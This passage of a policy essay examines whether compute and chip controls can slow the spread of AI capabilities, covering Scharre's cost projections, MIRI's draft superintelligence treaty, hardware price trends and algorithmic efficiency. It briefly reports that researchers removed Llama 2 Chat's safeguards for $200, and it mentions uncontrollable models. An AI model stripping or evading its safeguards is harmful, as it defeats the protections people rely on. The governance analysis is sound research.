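In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how much time controls would buy. He assumed that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months, which together cut the cost of a fixed level of performance about 3.7-fold a year. He also assumed that spending on frontier models would double roughly every ten months. He then calculated what the same models would cost a developer limited to 2020-level chips.

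| Year | New frontier model | The same model on 2020 chips | Model as good as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 2024 | $300 million | $1 billion | $4 million |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | Over $10 billion | $250,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run. Scharre concluded that the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, although his rates give about 740-fold. Developers cut off from new chips could not afford to keep up with the frontier, but better algorithms would keep cutting their costs, so they would reach each capability two to three years late. The delay formula gives a similar answer. By 2027 the old chips would make training ten times as expensive, and algorithms that improve 2.7-fold a year take 2.3 years to offset that. Each further year of controls would add about four months to the delay. Scharre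 therefore expected restrictions on compute to "slow, but not halt" the spread of capabilities, and he thought they would work better alongside export controls on some trained models.

Frontier developers have needed less compute than he projected. He expected the first training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024 if trends continued, but the largest runs probably didn't pass that mark until 2025. Even allowing for slower growth in spending, he projected 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, which implies about 10²⁷ in 2026. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

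This complicates plans to oversee AI through large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that Scharre thought could stay useful for years as the frontier moved far beyond it. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would have fallen below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters that nobody monitors may already be big enough. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the models but not all, and that the largest probably used more compute.

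The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the threshold. At Scharre's rate of hardware improvement, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $80 million in 2026, far less than the $1.5 billion he projected for a frontier model. Small companies still can't get Anthropic's results for that price, because they lack its unpublished methods and the compute it uses for experiments. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. A regulator would therefore probably do better to oversee developers with a lot of total compute than to wait for a single enormous training run.

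The delay has also been shorter than Scharre projected. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, and the best of them came from Z.ai, a Chinese company subject to US chip controls. The comparison is an imperfect test because Scharre's projection left out distillation and assumed no progress in Chinese chipmaking. It also assumed perfect enforcement, though he warned that Chinese labs could smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad.

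Chinese hardware still lags. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But the gap in capabilities is evidently smaller. The release dates in Scharre's report are a better guide to the delay than its cost projections. Open-source equivalents appeared 14 months after GPT-3 but only seven months after GPT-3.5. For capabilities that others can copy, the head start now looks closer to months than years.

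### Where a head start does not help

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions under which their argument fails. One is a performance ceiling, a point beyond which better performance has little or no practical value. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget brings almost no benefit. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. The leader then has no stronger model to use for defence, though it can still run more copies of its model.

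General-purpose AI does not seem close to such a ceiling. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to pace frontier development, which would make little sense if they expected progress to stop by itself. But a single dangerous skill could have its own ceiling. Once a cheap model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, a better model adds little for that purpose.

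Specialised models are a particular problem for oversight. Training AlphaFold 2, a later version of the protein model, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The Biden order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that controls on models this small could be ineffective or could burden many harmless projects. A dangerous model can also be made by cheaply modifying an expensive one. Researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single chip and $200. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. That is plausible for hacking but less certain for biology.

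The most serious limit is that some capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that a better model can't make up for it. Pilz and colleagues cite a review that found the balance between offence and defence varied widely across military technologies, with missiles probably favouring offence. In biology, defenders with an excellent protein model may still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A head start would still give governments time for other precautions, such as controls on laboratory equipment, but the leaders' better models would add little protection. A model that nobody can control would be useless for defence, and falling costs would let more actors build one. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may need ways to restrict development itself, such as moratoria on particular areas of research.

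## The argument that the trend itself can be slowed

Some writers think governments can slow the fall in costs, because better chips and better algorithms require money, skilled people and legal permission, which governments could withhold. Others take falling costs as given, whether they consider access controls futile or think the controls can delay the spread of AI capabilities.

Slowing the trend would also make every other control last longer. The delay formula, ln k / ln g, shows how much. With the historical rates for image recognition, a control that makes training ten times as expensive for some actor has these effects:

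| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3.6-fold | 1.8 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years |
| Neither | None | No end on a constant budget |

Stopping algorithmic progress would slow the spread of AI capabilities far more than stopping chip progress would. It would also be much harder, because advanced chips come from a few enormous factories, while anyone with a computer can develop an algorithm.

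On this view, a predictable fall in cost is a reason to act early. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that somebody will eventually be able to train a superintelligence on a laptop, and that only controls far more invasive than nuclear inspections could prevent it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that society would see this coming years ahead and could stop making chips and algorithms more efficient in time. Nick Tarleton, another participant, pointed out that the two imagined the method being discovered in different ways. Habryka assumed that somebody would first have to do more expensive experiments, which governments could notice and stop. If a few theorists could find the method without such experiments, there might be no warning.

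### Slowing chip progress

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, made an early case for acting on chip factories. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It had lasted more than 60 years, which suggests that it is hard to stop, but Gwern notes that nobody had seriously tried and that governments had subsidised chip research for most of that time.

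Chip factories are an obvious target because there are so few. About 20 manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make the 20- to 22-nanometre chips that were advanced in 2012. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998. By 2017, TSMC's next one was expected to cost $20 billion, not far below the $25–30 billion, in 2012 dollars, that the United States spent to build the first atomic bombs. Regulation might push production into small, hidden factories, but Gwern thinks these would lose so much economy of scale that their chips would be expensive and progress would slow anyway.

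Gwern was mainly concerned with brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer and would need enormous computing power. Slowing hardware would make emulation less likely to arrive before AI built from clever algorithms. This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow today's AI, because a government that held back only chips would let algorithms, the faster of the two trends, keep improving. Gwern also claims only that slowing chips looks feasible, not that it would be a good idea. The option is still under discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists slowing or stopping the production of frontier chips among the plans that policymakers could consider if they had better tools for governing compute.

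### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal would restrict chips, training and research together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement led by the United States and China. The aim is to postpone superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

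| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods, and with the consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
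| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used. The chip limit helps enforce this ceiling. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, but training one above the ceiling would be impractical.

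Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and register the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. Members normally could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

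The agreement would do little about dangerous skills that released models already have. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to take them back. The ban on further training would still allow most fine-tuning, even of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, because fine-tuning takes so little compute. The draft also focuses more on training than on use, so like other training thresholds it would miss gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

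The most unusual part is the restriction on research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

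Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on chips would not last without it. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single H100 in about two and a half years to keep the same protection. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the limit would reach ordinary home computers one to two years later. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that developers who are catching up with older capabilities might cut the compute they need 60-fold a year, which would bring the limit down to one chip in about eight months.

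Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a simpler response to better algorithms, which is to let an international agency lower its compute limit to compensate. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall about 240-fold in five years, and it would soon cover equipment that many ordinary businesses own. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

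### The nuclear comparison

Many parts of the MIRI draft come from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The research restrictions also have precedents. Under a 1946 US law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

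*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which most countries give up nuclear weapons for access to nuclear power. The draft offers a similar bargain by letting members buy and use AI chips under supervision. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war, so they need a better record than that of nuclear control.

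On LessWrong, Habryka argued that the IAEA regime has held back research into cheaper nuclear weapons, and that governments could hold back AI algorithms in much the same way. Another participant disagreed, saying that anyone may do basic research on enriching uranium with lasers, an idea from the 1970s, and that officials step in only when someone tries to build a working system. Habryka agreed that this was roughly his model, and said officials would ignore most computer science but stop a paper showing how to double training efficiency.

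The laser example also shows how much nuclear control has depended on luck. People have studied laser enrichment for decades, and it hasn't turned out to be radically cheaper than centrifuges. AI researchers, by contrast, find ways every year to get the same results with much less computing, which reduces the need for the chips that inspectors would count.

Encryption is probably a closer comparison. The US and British governments kept a near monopoly on advanced methods for about 30 years after the Second World War, while the machines were expensive. In the 1970s, academics rediscovered and published some of the secret methods, and by the early 1990s home computers could run them. Scher and colleagues cite the old US export rules on encryption as a precedent, but those rules failed once the technology became cheap. At most, the case supports acting before a technology becomes cheap.

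### Why the United States and China might agree

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Falling costs increase the number of countries that could catch up, which is a reason for the two leaders to agree to a halt while they still have most of the chips and talent.

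Writers on LessWrong who support cooperation argue that great powers share an interest in keeping powerful weapons from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were further apart economically and ideologically than the United States and China are now. American and Chinese officials also kept talking in secret after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Sceptics reply that chipmaking countries would never agree to end their research, and that China might ignore the danger and build up its own industry.

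Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI therefore proposes to start small, with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then track their own chips, warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking compliance before they negotiated limits. Some pressure now comes from inside the industry. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, a much weaker request than a halt lasting decades.

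### How much compute new algorithms need

If limits on computing were enough to slow research, governments would not need to police it directly. New methods need experiments, so a researcher with few chips might find fewer new methods. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft.

He identified 36 innovations that developers had used to pre-train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they were based on. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he added up the compute for every model trained in its experiments. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips at once but very little total computation.

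| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind modern language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 0.1 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 2.6 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | About 50 |

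Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are stricter than the MIRI draft's thresholds for monitoring. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

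The study probably understates how much compute the innovations took. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other teams often use much more compute to check that a method still works at a larger scale. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of closed developers, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would waste less, run their chips for longer and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

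A more basic limit is that he counted innovations without weighing them by how much each contributed to progress. Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Caps would not have come close to stopping the transformer, one of the most important innovations, because its inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016.

Innovations are taking more compute to develop. Among those that needed a significant amount, total compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Excluding methods that need almost no compute, the median total would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

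The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, also gives compute a larger role. Based on interviews and surveys, it assumes that ten times more compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. With one forecaster's settings, if compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the full automation of coding is delayed from 2030 to 2039. If compute stops growing two years later, the delay is only to March 2031. These dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why people who want to slow the trend want to act soon.

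Barnett cautions that his results do not prove algorithmic progress is unmanageable. He thinks governments would have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws on research.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Enforcing the limit of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running most models but not for training large ones.

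Another weakness of the draft is that every member of the governing council must consent to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or withdraw.

Research is harder to inspect than chips because people can pass on an idea in conversation. Scher and colleagues reply that the research depends on few people, estimating that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and protect those who report violations. Most researchers also want a legal job and a good reputation, so ending funding and publication would stop much of the work. Habryka was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough.

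This seems plausible for the expensive research that the leading companies do now, but much less so for a small group working on a new approach, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A state could also hide a classified programme. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers will achieve far less if AI systems can automate AI research. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so tracking a few thousand people would probably work less well now than when MIRI published its draft.

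### What it would cost, and who would hold power

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, including medical and scientific ones. Scher and colleagues accept this delay and losses for industry and financial markets. They would keep existing models in use and allow specialised ones. Restricting chips could do wider damage, because almost every industry uses them. Gwern warns that slower economic growth causes deaths, especially among the poor.

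Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, has much less reason to accept a halt, particularly because models already released would stay in circulation.

The agreement would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control data centres, and it would allow members to use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse some of these powers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the agreement would. That is a good answer if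 superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is far off, governments would still begin the surveillance immediately, to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

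## How steadily hardware has become cheaper

The delays in the earlier calculations depend partly on chips improving at a steady rate. People who expect this often cite Moore's law, which strictly concerns only the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip. They also use the name for increases in speed, falls in the energy each operation takes, and growth in the computation a dollar buys. Only computation per dollar bears directly on who can afford AI. If a new chip has twice as many transistors but costs twice as much, a small developer may gain nothing from it.

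### What ended in the mid-2000s

Until the mid-2000s, the four trends moved together, because smaller transistors were better in almost every way. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly:

P = c · V² · f

Here c is the capacitance, which measures how much charge each switch takes, V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction, so that twice as many fit on a chip. Each transistor's capacitance falls 1.4-fold, and it can run at a 1.4-fold lower voltage and switch 1.4 times as fast. By the formula, each transistor uses half as much power, so the new chip does 2.8 times as much work on the same electricity. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it in the 1970s.

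It ended when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. At a constant voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many would give off twice the heat. Chipmakers therefore mostly stopped raising the speed and put several processors on each chip instead. Each round of shrinking could still double the work a chip could do, but the chip needed about 1.4 times the power.

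Transistor counts kept rising after that, and energy per operation kept falling, though more slowly. Gains in speed slowed the most. The speed at which a processor can carry out a single sequence of steps grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018, according to a 2018 lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that Peake cites in *AI Chip Architectures*. This slowdown hurt AI less than most software, because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of simple processors can share that work. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built for video games, contain thousands of such processors.

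### How fast computation per dollar has grown

Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, used the theoretical performance of GPUs and a large collection of benchmark results to check whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, but recent data suggested that the same drop was taking closer to twelve years. Grace called her conclusion tentative because her sources contradicted one another and the prices did not match older trends.

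*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) also cites estimates that show a slowdown. The amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the most recent decade. The price of renting GPUs in Amazon's cloud had not changed since at least 2017.

The chips that AI developers use improved faster than that. Pilz and colleagues' figure of a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021 is for GPUs of this kind. The electronics site ALLPCB gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for general-purpose ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate, for the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, is higher, at 49% a year.

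| Hardware | Period | Yearly gain per dollar | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in general | 1940s to about 2021 | 35% | 2.3 years | Lohn and Musser |
| Computing in general | The decade to about 2021 | 15–26% | 3–5 years | Lohn and Musser |
| GPUs and other processors | The decades before the slowdown | 78% | 1.2 years | Grace |
| GPUs and other processors | The years up to 2017 | 21% | 3.6 years | Grace |
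| Machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 41% | 2 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI chips, by generation | Since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| AI chips, by what buyers spent | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The newest figure probably doesn't reflect a real acceleration. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 chip models, and divided it by what buyers spent, adjusted for inflation. This measure grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 accounted for about 70% of spending. An analyst with data only up to that point would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. The measure then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which accounted for almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The trend therefore covers three years and one big change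 of generation, and its uncertainty range runs from 36% to 66%.

The figure also depends on whose price one uses. For the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. Some of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which outside customers pay. More competition could therefore make computation cheaper for them without better transistors, although there is a limit to how far a margin can shrink.

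### Gains that chipmakers can make only once

Much of the progress since 2016 came from doing less precise arithmetic. Computers traditionally store a number in 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and each time designers halve the number of bits, a chip can handle about twice as many numbers. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Reaching 4 bits takes three halvings, which gives about an eightfold gain, or about 26% a year over nine years.

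Epoch AI sees little or no room for further progress from number formats smaller than those in use today. Even one-bit numbers, the smallest possible, would bring only another fourfold gain. The newest formats may still bring some benefit, because new formats have taken three or four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI.

How much progress a study finds depends on how it treats lower-precision number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out the faster formats that AI developers use. On the 32-bit measure, chips hardly improved for several years. Lohn and Musser calculated that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, did only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Yet lower precision had helped Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three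 times faster than those of 2017.

Specialised circuits brought a second large gain. According to Peake, Google's first TPU, a chip built only for neural networks, ran them with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor. Nvidia added similar circuits to its GPUs in 2017. ALLPCB reports that these circuits do 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast as the ordinary circuits do 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits accounts for a factor of two, so the specialised design accounts for the other factor of about five.

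Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of 49% a year. The estimate already removes most of the benefit of shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. But it includes the fivefold gain from the specialised circuits, which the P100 lacked. Without that gain, the improvement would have been roughly sevenfold, or about 25% a year. That is close to the rate Grace found for computing in general, and it may be a better guide to the future than 49%, unless designers find another gain as large.

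New kinds of chip might keep making hardware cheaper. Hennessy and Patterson predicted in 2018 that many would appear, and dozens are now in serious development. But this sort of progress comes in jumps and depends on somebody having a good idea, whereas Dennard scaling gave engineers a method they could follow for decades.

### What buyers paid in 2025 and 2026

Small developers usually rent chips by the hour, and rents went up in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an H100 had risen 40% by early in the year. Cloud companies ran short of chips because Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter and open-weight models were attracting many more users.

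The price of renting an H100 rose by 40%, although one would expect it to fall as better chips appear. The H100 came out in 2022 and was by then near the age at which developers usually stop using a chip to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, they typically publish the last frontier model trained on a given chip 3.9 years after the chip's release.

H100 rental prices stayed high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, 4.6% more than a month earlier. The median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of the discount big customers get.

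The price of computation therefore rose for people who kept renting the same chip. It is less clear whether it rose for the market as a whole. Epoch AI's purchase-price series, which ends in 2025, shows a dollar buying more each year. Renters could also switch to newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that in late November 2026 Nvidia's B300 cost $10.85 an hour to rent and the older B200 $9.52. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), B300-generation systems do 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, so each operation costs about a quarter less. But they read from memory no faster, so a customer whose work depends mainly on memory speed might pay 14% more for the same performance.

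Memory was also one of the main reasons for the shortage. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory chips beside the processor. AI chips used over 90% of the world's output of this memory in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. A Micron executive called the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in his 25 years in the industry. The other bottleneck in 2025 was advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Epoch AI found no shortage of the processors themselves, so better transistors do little to relieve this kind of shortage.

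Electricity is another constraint, because a chip that draws 1,000 watts is useless without a grid connection. Data centres also need buildings and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. If server prices halved and nothing else changed, computation would become only 30% cheaper.

Better energy efficiency also lowers the electricity cost of computing. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, an improvement of about 32% a year. Epoch AI gives two figures for the general trend, roughly 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but the second is closer to 30% a year. At either rate, energy efficiency has improved about as fast as computation per dollar, so electricity has not yet become a much larger part of the cost.

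Shortages have pushed up prices before. Lohn and Musser reported in 2022 that GPUs were selling for two or three times their retail price, and they thought the cost of computation might rise as demand outran supply. Instead, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The current shortage could last longer, though. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, measured in tokens, was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing those tokens are.

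Higher rental prices for chips do little to keep dangerous capabilities from small groups. A run of 10²² operations takes 16 H100s about a week and costs roughly $7,400 at the October transaction price. Another 40% increase would bring that to about $10,300. By the delay formula, a lasting 40% increase sets back an actor on a fixed budget by about a year if only chips are improving, but by only about three months if algorithms also improve at their historical rate. Shortages matter more to companies that need tens of thousands of chips, and some of these companies cannot get enough at any price they are willing to pay.

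### Running agents depends on more than arithmetic

All the rates so far measure arithmetic, which is a reasonable guide to the cost of training but a poorer one to the cost of running a finished model. A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again. The weights of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, take up about 500 gigabytes. Each reading can serve hundreds of users, but the chips still spend most of this second stage waiting for data.

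AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, place especially heavy demands on memory because they keep track of so much earlier text. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. Li used a new index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as he explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

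The 4.6-fold growth measures total capacity, which also grows when companies buy more chips, so it does not show that running an agent became 4.6 times cheaper. Comparing the two numbers shows that the stock of chips could do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as a year before. A measure of computation per dollar that counts only arithmetic therefore probably understates how much hardware has improved for people who run agents. Regulators who measure a data centre by its arithmetic, as the MIRI draft does when it counts chips in H100 equivalents, would underestimate its capacity for agent work in the same way.

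Some of this gain may also be a one-off. Arithmetic performance had improved faster than memory for years, and chipmakers have been correcting that imbalance by using more memory, which is now scarce.

### The next decade

Transistors cannot shrink much further. Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a part five nanometres wide is only about 20 atoms across. Chipmakers can still stack circuits or connect several pieces of silicon in one package, but the extra silicon costs money and gives off heat. These methods raise the number of transistors on a chip more easily than they lower the price of each one.

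The thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A current chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second uses about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some 30 million times as much. No practical chip will get near the minimum, because each operation involves many bits and has to be reliable. Still, ten more years of improvement at 30% a year would raise efficiency only about 14-fold, which is far smaller than that gap. Progress will probably be limited much sooner by leakage and the energy needed to move data along wires.

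The cost of building factories could become a limit sooner. In the figures Gwern collected, the price of a leading chip factory doubled about every five years between 1998 and 2017. Computation still became cheaper because each factory's output was worth much more. But manufacturers now rely on AI companies to buy that output, and if those companies' spending fell sharply, manufacturers might delay the next generation of factories. Rising costs have also driven out most of TSMC's competitors, which leaves buyers exposed to one company's prices and to any disruption in Taiwan.

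Progress in chips is therefore quite likely to slow over the next decade. It could also stop completely, but present data give little support for predicting that. Neither would keep AI capabilities expensive. In the earlier example, the cost of training a capability has to fall 10,000-fold before individuals can afford it. Suppose that algorithms keep improving at their historical rate for image recognition.

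| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | Years until the cost has fallen 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 49%, as in 2023–2025 | 7.0 |
| 41%, as in 2006–2021 | 7.2 |
| 25%, the rate without the gain from specialised circuits | 8.0 |
| None | 10.0 |

If chips stopped improving, individuals would wait only about three years longer than if chips kept improving at their 2006–2021 rate. If algorithms stopped improving but chips kept improving at that rate, the wait would be about 27 years.

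## How fast better algorithms have cut the cost of training

Those waiting times assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result 2.5-fold a year, a rate that comes from image recognition. For language models, researchers' central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year, and researchers disagree about what the number measures. Some of the gains that seem to come from a steady flow of new ideas may come from a few older ideas that work better the more compute a developer has.

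### Gains that change with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the compute spent, though researchers usually quote it as a single factor. If a new method needs C / f(C) operations to match the result of an old method using C operations, the gain at C is f(C). "Method" covers the design of the network, the training procedure, and how the developer divides compute between a larger model and more data.

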